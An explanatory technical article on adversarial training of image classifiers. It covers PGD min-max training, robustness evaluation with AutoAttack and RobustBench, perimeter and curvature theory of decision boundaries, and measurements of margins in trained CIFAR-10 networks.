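# Adversarial training, decision boundaries, and the case for combining it with other training methods

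## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the training algorithm

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, harder to fool. Each training step searches for a small change to the input that raises the model's error as much as possible, then adjusts the model to label the changed input correctly. The method exists because ordinary training leaves networks vulnerable to changes that people cannot see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted a photograph's pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, which changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image network, gave the photograph.

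Adversarial training makes networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples but does not remove the vulnerability, and it usually makes them less accurate on ordinary images. Researchers have therefore combined it with extra data, other training objectives and separate defences, hoping for more protection or a smaller loss of accuracy. It is hard to tell whether a given combination helps, because measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it.

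### Scores, boundaries and budgets

A classifier turns an input x into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an image, x is the list of pixel values. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that is the field's usual benchmark, has ten classes, so a classifier for it produces ten scores. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal, and the prediction changes when an input crosses it. The margin of an example is its distance to the decision boundary.

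An example's margin depends on the norm used to measure distance, so the norm has to be stated. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single coordinate, while the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A threat model defines what an attacker may do. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) write it as the set of all valid inputs within distance ε of the original, where ε is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the max norm, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Researchers choose budgets small enough that the true label should not change. An adversarial example is an allowed input that the model misclassifies even though it classified the original correctly.

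Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every allowed alteration or, in practice, under a stated attack. An example counts towards true robust accuracy when the model labels it correctly and its margin exceeds ε. A network can have excellent clean accuracy even when nearly all its test images lie very close to a decision boundary.

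### A linear example

With two classes, only the difference between their scores matters, so the model can use a single score. Let that score be w·x with w = (2, −1), and let the model predict +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The input x = (0.5, 0.2) has true label +1. Its score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the model classifies it correctly.

Now allow an attacker to move each coordinate by at most ε. The first weight is positive, so lowering the first coordinate lowers the score; the second weight is negative, so raising the second coordinate lowers it too. The worst score is

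2(0.5 − ε) − (0.2 + ε) = 0.8 − 3ε.

The worst score is 0.5 at ε = 0.1, so the label stays the same, but it is −0.1 at ε = 0.3, so the label flips. The margin in the max norm is the ε at which the worst score reaches zero, which is 0.8/3, or about 0.267. The margin in the Euclidean norm is 0.8/√5, or about 0.358.

The factor 3 is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, the most damaging max-norm change moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. If the input has n coordinates and the average weight has size m, the drop is εmn, which grows with n even though each coordinate still changes by only ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates (32 by 32 pixels, three colours), so changes too small to see can add up to a large shift in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks have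 adversarial examples mainly because they behave almost linearly.

### The min-max objective and one training step

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number (usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class) that grows as the prediction gets worse. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

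min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label, E is the average over the data, and S is the set of alterations δ that the threat model allows. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. The formula is appealing because it covers a class of attacks instead of a particular one. If the worst-case loss at an input is small enough, no allowed alteration of that input makes the network misclassify it.

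For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem with a formula, as the linear example permits. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss, α is the step size, and the projection Π returns the result to the allowed set. The CIFAR-10 experiments use ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, with pixel values from 0 to 255. One training step on one image runs as follows.

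1. Start at a random allowed point by adding to each pixel a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project. In the max norm this means clipping: a pixel that has drifted 9 levels from its original value goes back to 8. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven moves.
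4. Treat the final altered image as the training example. Compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights so as to lower that loss.

Seven moves of 2 add up to 14, so a pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range can travel most of the way to the other. Each training step doesn't need several random starts, because the image gets a new one in the next pass through the data. The search takes seven gradient computations on top of the one that ordinary training needs, which is why *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still treats the amount of computation as the main obstacle to using multi-step training on large datasets and networks.

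One such step can be worked out by hand for the linear example. The calculation uses ε = 0.3 and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−score)), which is the cross-entropy for a two-class model when the true label is +1. The worst allowed input is (0.2, 0.5), with score −0.1 and loss 0.744, compared with a loss of 0.371 at the original input. A gradient step on this altered input at learning rate 1 changes w from (2, −1) to about (2.105, −0.738). The original input now scores 0.905 and ‖w‖₁ has fallen from 3 to 2.843, so the margin has grown from 0.267 to 0.318 and no change within ε = 0.3 can flip the label. An ordinary step on the unaltered input gives w = (2.155, −0.938) and a margin of 0.288, which is still below ε. Part of the difference arises because the loss is steeper at the altered input, which makes the step longer. But the adversarial step also lowered ‖w‖₁, which multiplies ε in the worst-case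 drop in score, while the ordinary step raised it.

Adversarial training had a large effect on real images. The widest CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% and 3.5%. Adversarial training therefore raised accuracy under this attack by about 42 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 8, but the network still mislabelled more than half of the attacked images.

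### What an approximate search leaves open

The guarantee in the min-max objective holds only for the true inner maximum, but PGD can stop at any of the many local maxima that a deep network's loss has within the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they found were far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They concluded that attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where gradient methods do not find them. The experiment is good evidence about what gradient-based attacks can find, but it cannot rule out worse adversarial examples.

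Adversarial training fails badly when its search for adversarial examples is too weak. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with a single step of full size ε along the sign of the gradient, which finds the worst-case perturbation for a linear model. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network against that one-step attack, its accuracy was 95.1% under the attack, higher than its 90.3% on clean images, but 0.0% under PGD. Teymourian and colleagues examined the loss around individual examples as this collapse sets in. They found that the decision boundary begins to wrap around the original image and the attacked copy, leaving a pocket of misclassified inputs between them. A single fixed step jumps over this pocket, while a multi-step search enters it.

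Even an exact inner maximisation can miss an alteration that causes an error, because cross-entropy is only a stand-in for misclassification. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a ten-class model and two candidate alterations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. The cross-entropy losses are 2.21 and 0.71, so a loss-maximising attacker picks the first alteration, which leaves the label correct, over the second, which flips it. Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead maximise the best wrong score minus the correct score, which is positive exactly when the model errs, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. Their method avoided robust overfitting, in which robust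 accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data. Its final robustness on CIFAR-10 was only comparable to that of standard methods, which suggests that the mismatch does less harm in practice than the example might imply.

The theoretical justification for the weight update is also incomplete. Mądry and colleagues relied on Danskin's theorem, a result about the gradient of a maximum, to derive that stepping against the gradient at a worst-case input lowers the worst-case loss. They acknowledged that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) adds that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample to the derivation itself,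 showing that even at an optimal adversarial example, the update can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

The theorem shows how this can happen. Suppose two alterations tie for the worst loss, and their gradients with respect to the weights are a and b. When the weights move in direction h, the worst-case loss changes at a rate equal to the larger of h·a and h·b. A training step on the alteration with gradient a moves along −a, which gives the rates −‖a‖² and −a·b. If a and b point in broadly opposite directions, a·b is negative, so the second rate is positive and the worst-case loss rises, because the step reduces the loss on one alteration but increases it on the other. Latorre and colleagues built an update that accounts for this and found it steadier early in training. Yet plain PGD training still did better for networks with the usual components (ReLU activations and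 batch normalisation), and they report that current theory cannot explain why. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating between attack and update may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, in a setting where a robust equilibrium exists.

Adversarial training can still be effective, but low training loss does not guarantee robustness, so someone has to attack the finished network to find out how robust it is.

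### AutoAttack and RobustBench

That measurement has the same difficulty. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient method is known. When one attack fails on an image, another may still succeed. Any robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it. For example, the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

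AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that results would no longer depend on how hard or how skilfully each team attacked its own defence. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of score differences that does not change when all scores are multiplied by the same factor. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest edit to the image that changes its predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the model's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

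The ratio is there because the gradient of cross-entropy, which an attack would otherwise follow, can vanish. It rounds to zero in computer arithmetic when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1. One published model that Croce and Hein tested appeared to have 79.67% robust accuracy under their cross-entropy version of PGD, but had 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant restores much of the missing gradient without changing its predictions.

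This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradients are useless to the attack, not because its margins are larger. The damaging inputs still exist, but the attack fails to find them. A telltale sign, described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that black-box attacks succeed without using the network's gradients where white-box attacks fail despite having full access to the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found gradient masking in seven of nine defences from a single conference.

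Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The model of Mądry and colleagues dropped only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

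RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this test. It ranks defended image classifiers under fixed budgets, which are 8/255 in the max norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the max norm for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models whose predictions involve chance, and models that run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because standard attacks tend to fail on these models whether or not they are robust. They also flag any entry on which Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. A separate column gives the best known estimate of robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if another attack has fooled the model more often.

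A high rank thus means that a model withstood a strong, uniform test against one narrow kind of alteration. Croce and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee safety in deployment. The leaderboard is also a poor guide to how much making a model robust lowers its clean accuracy, because almost all the models it lists are defended. *VanillaBench* (2026) aims to provide the missing ordinary baselines.

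### What combining can mean

Claims that adversarial training "combines well" with something else cover different operations, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Most often, researchers add other techniques to the same training run to produce a single network. Goodfellow and colleagues were already combining adversarial training with dropout, which switches off random units during training. TRADES also takes this approach, using a loss that penalises disagreement between the predictions on an input and on its altered copy. So do the top methods on RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues described as variants of PGD training with enhancements such as extra data, early stopping and weight averaging (keeping a running average of the weights over training).

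A different approach is to add a second defence to a trained network, such as a filter on its inputs, a change to its internal features, or another network whose output is combined with its own. The attacker then faces a new system, and an attack that worked on the original network may fail because of the added part.

Finally, "combining" can refer to protecting one model against several risks, such as alterations in more than one norm, or adversarial examples together with leakage of training data. Protecting a model against one risk may leave it less protected against another. Croce and colleagues found that various methods of training for max-norm robustness made networks worse at recognising images unlike anything in their training data.

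Two methods are complementary if combining them gives higher robust accuracy under an adaptive attack than either gives alone. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. To show that methods A and B are complementary, an experiment has to report robust accuracy for A alone, for B alone and for both together, with the same data, architecture and budget, and the attack on the combination has to take both methods into account. The experiment should also report accuracy on unaltered inputs in each case, because a combination can gain robustness simply by giving up more of that accuracy.

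Many published comparisons lack one of these parts. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial training to a network with dropout, the error on unaltered handwritten digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. The comparison did not include a network with adversarial training but no dropout, and it did not measure robustness, so it does not show whether the two methods together protect better than either alone.

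Fitting the attack to the defense matters just as much, because every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a poorly chosen one overstates the combination's robustness. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was an adversarially trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Another entry adds MeanSparse to the same network, an operator that thins out its internal features after training. The pair reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.57 points. It fell to 73.10%, slightly below the network alone, under a version of PGD that replaces the operator with a smoother approximation when computing gradients.

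## Theory of how the inner maximisation moves the boundary

For a linear model, an attack of size ε in the max norm lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, so training against the attack penalises large weights. For other models, the attack also acts like a penalty added to ordinary training. The form of this penalty explains where adversarial training puts the decision boundary, though the exact results hold only in settings much simpler than a deep network.

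### A penalty on the slope of the loss

Close to an input x, the loss is roughly its value at x plus a term proportional to the alteration:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL

The attacker chooses δ to make the last term as large as possible. Under a max-norm budget, the best choice moves every coordinate by ε along the sign of the gradient, which adds ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Under a Euclidean budget, it follows the gradient and adds ε times the gradient's length. For any norm, the largest value of δ·g within the budget is ε‖g‖\*, where ‖·‖\* denotes the dual norm. Therefore

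max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL‖\*

To a first approximation, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on how steeply the loss rises around each example. In a two-class model with logistic loss, the predicted label changes when the loss reaches log 2, or about 0.693. If an example's loss starts below that level, a slower rise puts the boundary further from the example.

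The linear example shows how the approximation's error grows with ε. The loss at the original input was 0.371, and the dual norm of its gradient is 0.930. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.464, and the true value is 0.474. At ε = 0.3 it gives 0.650, but the true value is 0.744. The approximation now also gives the wrong label, since 0.650 is below 0.693 and 0.744 is above it. Tripling the budget made the error about nine times larger, as expected from a first-order expansion. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the error is at most λε²/2. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) relies on a bound of this kind for smooth models. ReLU networks do not strictly satisfy the condition because their gradients jump.

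Early experiments supported the approximation. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), networks trained with the gradient penalty behaved almost identically to adversarially trained ones, and the penalty also helped against iterative attacks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) gives a way to train with a squared version of the penalty that takes little compute. The algorithm takes a short step of length h along the input gradient, divides the resulting change in loss by h and penalises the square of the result.

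The agreement holds only for small budgets. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Tiana C., 2026) replaces the inner search with a linearised estimate computed from the network's weights. The resulting networks matched those from 40-step PGD training up to a relative Euclidean budget of 0.012 and those from three-step training up to 0.02, but did worse at larger budgets.

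A network can also satisfy the penalty without becoming robust, because the penalty constrains the slope of the loss only at the training examples. The loss can be flat there and rise steeply a short distance away. Training against a one-step attack relies on the same expansion, which helps explain why the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had no robustness to PGD.

The mathematical link is also weaker than the formula suggests. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, describe the link as mostly formal. Earlier work made it rigorous for residual networks, but only in the limit of small ε and without showing that the two objectives have similar minimisers.

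### Adversarial error as a perimeter

For classification with two classes, there is an exact result that holds at any budget. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, describe a classifier by the region A of inputs that it labels 1; it labels everything else 0. They use the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is simply the error rate. The adversarial error is the share of examples that an attacker with budget ε can get misclassified. They proved that

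adversarial error of A = ordinary error of A + ε · Per(A)

where ε · Per(A) is the share of the data made up of

- class 0 examples that lie outside A but closer than ε to it, and
- class 1 examples that lie inside A but closer than ε to its edge.

The proof works by counting the examples on which an attack succeeds. These are the examples the classifier already gets wrong, which make up the ordinary error, and those it gets right with a margin below ε, which make up the extra term.

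The extra term behaves like a perimeter because these examples lie in a strip along the boundary. When ε is small, the amount of data in the strip is roughly ε times the boundary's length times the density of data along it, so dividing by ε leaves the length weighted by density. This weighted perimeter is therefore zero for a boundary through empty space, however long it is, and large for one through a crowded region. Mathematicians call this perimeter nonlocal because it depends on everything within ε of the boundary, not just the boundary itself.

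The attacker thus makes training favour short boundaries in regions with little data. Bungert and colleagues also proved that, when the attack budget is measured in Euclidean distance, at least one region that minimises adversarial error has a boundary without corners, even if every region that minimises ordinary error has a jagged one. TRADES uses the same split into ordinary error and error near the boundary, but lets the trainer choose the weight of the boundary term instead of tying it to ε.

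The theorem assumes very little about the data and holds for any distance measure. Its assumptions about the classifier and the training are much less realistic. It allows A to be almost any set of inputs, but a network can produce only some of these sets. It also assumes that the inner maximisation is exact and that the loss counts errors, whereas real training approximates the maximum with PGD and uses cross-entropy loss.

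The theorem applies to finite training sets, but their data sit at isolated points, so any boundary that stays at least ε from every point has zero perimeter. If examples of opposite classes are more than 2ε apart, many different boundaries achieve zero adversarial error on the training set. The theorem doesn't determine which of them training will find, or how that boundary will classify new examples.

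### A worked example: an island of class 1

Suppose the inputs are points on a line. One interval, 0.1 wide, contains 2% of the data, all of class 1, at a density of 0.2 per unit length. Class 0 data lie on both sides of it at a density of 0.5. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error labels exactly this interval as class 1 and makes no mistakes.

At ε = 0.01 the attacker can reach a strip 0.01 wide on each side of both endpoints. The outer strips hold 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1% of the data and the inner strips hold 2 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.4%, so keeping the island gives 1.4% adversarial error. Deleting the island by labelling everything class 0 is worse, with 2% error. The classifier then gets every island example wrong, but the attacker has no boundary to exploit.

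At ε = 0.06 the outer strips hold 6% of the data. The island is only 0.05 from centre to edge, so the attacker can also move all of its examples across the boundary, which adds 2%. Keeping the island now gives an adversarial error of 8%, while deleting it still gives 2%. Minimising adversarial error therefore removes the island and lowers clean accuracy by 2 percentage points, a small example of the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

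An intermediate option is to move both endpoints inwards by ε. The classifier then misclassifies the island's outermost examples, but the attacker can no longer push any class 0 example across the boundary.

| Budget ε | Keep the whole island | Move both endpoints in by ε | Delete the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.02 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.04 | 5.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
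| 0.06 | 8.0% | nothing left | 2.0% |

Shrinking the island is the best choice for every budget below 0.025. At ε = 0.01, shrinking it reduces clean accuracy by 0.4% but lowers the adversarial error from 1.4% to 0.8%. Between 0.025 and 0.05, shrinking ties with deletion because every class 1 example is either misclassified or within the attacker's reach. Above 0.05, deletion is the only optimum. As the budget grows, the boundary thus moves gradually away from the denser class, and then the island disappears.

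The calculation assumes that training can minimise the true adversarial error. A network trained on a finite sample with cross-entropy may not do so, but the example shows that small groups of one class are at risk when they lie close to dense groups of another.

### Small budgets and mean curvature flow

As ε shrinks, the strip gets thinner and the nonlocal perimeter should approach an ordinary length weighted by density. Bungert and Stinson proved this in the sense of Gamma-convergence, which is designed so that minimisers of the approximating problems lead to minimisers of the limit problem. When the class densities are continuous, the limit weights each piece of boundary by the total density of data there.

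When the densities jump, as they do at the edge of the island, the limit accounts for nearby boundaries with a smaller nonlocal perimeter. Keeping the whole island gives a nonlocal perimeter of 1.4, or 0.7 per endpoint, which is the sum of the densities on the two sides. Moving each endpoint slightly inwards puts the entire strip in the sparser class 1 data and reduces the perimeter to 0.2 per endpoint. The necessary move shrinks to zero with the budget, so Bungert and Stinson's limiting perimeter for the island is 0.4.

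It follows, under further conditions, that if several classifiers tie for the lowest ordinary error, adversarial training leads to one with the smallest weighted perimeter as the budget shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that the total density of the data stays above some positive value throughout a bounded region. Photographs are unlikely to satisfy this, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise.

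García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, asked how the best boundary moves as the budget grows from zero. They start from the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible ordinary error, and treat ε as time. On a line, suppose that b is the right-hand end of a class 1 interval. The class 1 examples to the left of b − ε are safe from attack, and so are the class 0 examples to the right of b + ε. Moving b slightly to the right saves some class 1 examples near b − ε and exposes some class 0 examples near b + ε. At the optimum the gain and the loss balance:

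w₁ρ₁(b − ε) = w₀ρ₀(b + ε)

Here w₁ and w₀ are the shares of the two classes in the data, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are their densities. García Trillos and Murray proved that, in one dimension and under mild assumptions, starting from the Bayes classifier and following this condition gives the best possible classifier for all budgets up to some positive limit. In higher dimensions they had to assume that a smooth solution exists.

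In higher dimensions the boundary can also bend, and for small ε its motion resembles mean curvature flow. Under this flow each point of a surface moves at a speed proportional to the surface's curvature there, so bumps flatten and small closed surfaces shrink. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, derived a weighted version in which the boundary of the class 1 region moves inwards at speed

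V = H − ∇log ρ · ν

where H is the mean curvature (positive for a ball), ρ is the total density of data and ν is the direction pointing into the region. The first term shortens the boundary and the second pushes it towards sparser data. In two dimensions with uniform density, a disc of radius r has H = 1/r, so it shrinks faster as it gets smaller and vanishes at time r²/2. A disc of class 1 can therefore disappear through curvature alone. The one-dimensional island has no curvature, and it shrinks because the data inside it are sparser than the data outside.

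Bungert and colleagues proved convergence to this flow for a modified procedure, not for standard adversarial training. The procedure starts from the Bayes classifier and repeatedly solves a small adversarial problem, each time using the previous classifier's labels as the new target. It gives more weight to inputs far from the previous boundary; without this weighting, the boundary would not move when ε is small. The proof also requires smooth densities and a smooth initial boundary, and it holds only until the flow first becomes singular, for example when a disc shrinks to a point. The result makes precise the idea that adversarial training shortens and smooths boundaries, and García Trillos and Murray note that experiments had already found less curved boundaries in robust classifiers. But it does not predict how much a given network's boundary will flatten at a budget of 8/255.

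### What gradient descent converges to

The perimeter results describe the best classifier, not the one that training finds. When many classifiers fit the training data perfectly, the one that training finds depends on the algorithm's implicit bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others. Researchers understand this bias best for linear models trained on linearly separable data.

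On such data the training loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the question is which direction the weight vector settles into. Ordinary gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that adversarial training converges to a robust max-margin direction instead. For a max-norm budget, this is the unit-length w that maximises

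min over i of ( yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ )

where yᵢ is +1 or −1. It is the direction that ordinary training would reach if a box of half-width ε, with the same label throughout, replaced each training example.

Suppose the examples (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) both have label +1, the boundary passes through the origin, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.25. Ordinary training converges to the weight direction (0.894, 0.447). Adversarial training converges to (1, 0), because the attacker can reduce the second coordinate of the first example to zero, so giving that coordinate weight no longer helps. The smaller of the two max-norm margins rises from 0.417 to 0.5, the largest possible value.

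With a Euclidean budget and a unit-length w, the attack lowers every example's score by the same amount, so adversarial and ordinary training converge to the same direction. Li and colleagues showed that adversarial training can converge much faster, with an error after T steps of order 1/√T, ignoring logarithms, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. This rate requires setting ε just below the largest achievable margin, with a gap that depends on T, and in practice nobody knows that margin in advance. If ε exceeds the largest margin, no linear classifier can withstand every attack. The weights then stay finite, and adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an explicit penalty on their size.

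These proofs cover full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step, and they require small step sizes. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, note that the earlier theorem for max-norm attacks required steps as small as e^(−√d), up to constants in the exponent, where d is the number of input coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is around 10⁻²⁴. They proved convergence to the robust max-margin direction for any constant step size, and improved the error after t steps from order 1/√(ln t) to order (ln ln t)/(ln t). They also used the pair of examples above to show that the new rate is the best possible. Convergence is still very slow, since (ln ln t)/(ln t) is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

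Large step sizes help ordinary logistic regression but can fail in adversarial training. With a well-chosen large step size, the ordinary loss falls roughly as 1/T² after T steps. Feng and Paudice proved that no such guarantee exists under max-norm attacks. For any T above a threshold, they constructed a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the step size. The dataset is a single example with one large coordinate and a huge number of coordinates smaller than ε. The weights on the small coordinates keep jumping back and forth across zero, and together they cancel the progress on the large one. The number of coordinates grows with T, so this worst-case result does not contradict convergence on any fixed dataset. But it suggests that inputs with many weak features can make adversarial training unstable.

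### Slow progress in a non-linear network

There is much less theory for non-linear networks. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed ordinary training of a network with two ReLU neurons on two examples, one at −1 and one at 1. The best boundary is at 0, where both examples have margin 1. They proved that once the network classifies both examples well enough for the loss to be below 0.5, gradient descent converges to this boundary from almost every starting point, but the error shrinks only as 1/ln t.

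The boundary's position is the difference between the neurons' biases divided by the difference between their weights. During training, the bias difference settles at a constant that depends on the starting point, while the weight difference grows only logarithmically. The constant is at least 1 in about a tenth of successful runs. In those runs, getting within 0.01 of the best margin requires a weight difference of about 100, which takes on the order of e¹⁰⁰ steps.

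Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to avoid the problem, but they are extrapolating from a network with four trainable parameters. A slow rate also does not necessarily mean a poor margin. According to their formulas, a typical successful run with their step size of 0.05 would be within about 4% of the best margin after a million steps. Their result also concerns training without an attacker. Li and colleagues proved, for linear models only, that adversarial training speeds up convergence. In their experiments with small networks that told handwritten 2s from 9s, adversarial training made accuracy on the unaltered training images rise faster, though the advantage shrank as the networks got wider.

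The linear results are hard to extend to deep networks because "margin" means something different there. In a linear model, the score divided by the size of the weights is the distance to the boundary. Gradient descent on a deep network tends to increase the score relative to the size of all the weights, but this need not increase the distance to the boundary in input space. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for some datasets, idealised gradient descent leads two-layer ReLU networks to solutions whose input margins are much smaller than the largest possible.

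## Measurements of decision boundaries in trained networks

Nobody can yet derive a deep network's margins from theory, so researchers estimate them by searching for a small change to the input that changes the predicted label, then measuring the size of that change. This estimate is an upper bound on the true margin, just as accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

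### Fifty directions around each image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary in many directions around each image. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. The adversarial training used perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

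For an image x, their search looks for the alteration δ that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label. The first term falls as the prediction gets worse, the second keeps the alteration short, and a binary search sets the weight κ. The alteration must change the label and keep every pixel within its valid range. The search then starts again, with the added condition that the new alteration be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 50 rounds it has 50 perpendicular directions, which start at the nearest boundary it could find and reach gradually further. To see what the boundary does between these directions, Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random mixtures of them and located the boundary along each.

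Paiton and colleagues used 100 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. The table shows how many of these images had a boundary further away than a given distance, in the first direction found and in the tenth. They report these results as accuracies, and dividing them by each network's clean accuracy gives the counts.

| Euclidean distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
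|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

Adversarial training moved the boundary much further from the images. The median distance in the first direction was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. But 28 of the 100 images still had a boundary within 0.5, the largest perturbation the training was meant to protect against.

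In both networks the distance grew slowly and smoothly as the search added directions, and the boundary was usually about as close between the directions as along them. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the older ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points and that they sit on sharp spikes of the boundary. The measured distances between the directions are probably too short, because they counted a random direction only if its boundary point was a valid image, which kept as few as 40% of directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

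The search found 50 directions for every image in both networks, which also implies that neither boundary is flat. In a linear classifier with ten classes, at most nine flat boundaries surround an image, so the search would find at most nine directions, ignoring the effect of the limits on pixel values.

With a sample of 100 images, each share in the table is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points either way, and a count of zero is compatible with a true share of up to 3%. Leaving out misclassified images probably raises the distances, because such images tend to lie closer to the boundary. The distances are upper bounds, so a larger one can reflect a larger margin or a less successful search. In this comparison, search error probably makes the gain from adversarial training look smaller than it is, because gradient-based searches work better on adversarially trained networks, whose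 loss is smoother.

### Curvature and neighbouring classes

The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier is a surface with 3,071 dimensions, one fewer than the input, and it can bend by a different amount in each. Paiton and colleagues describe the bending at a boundary point by its 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface.

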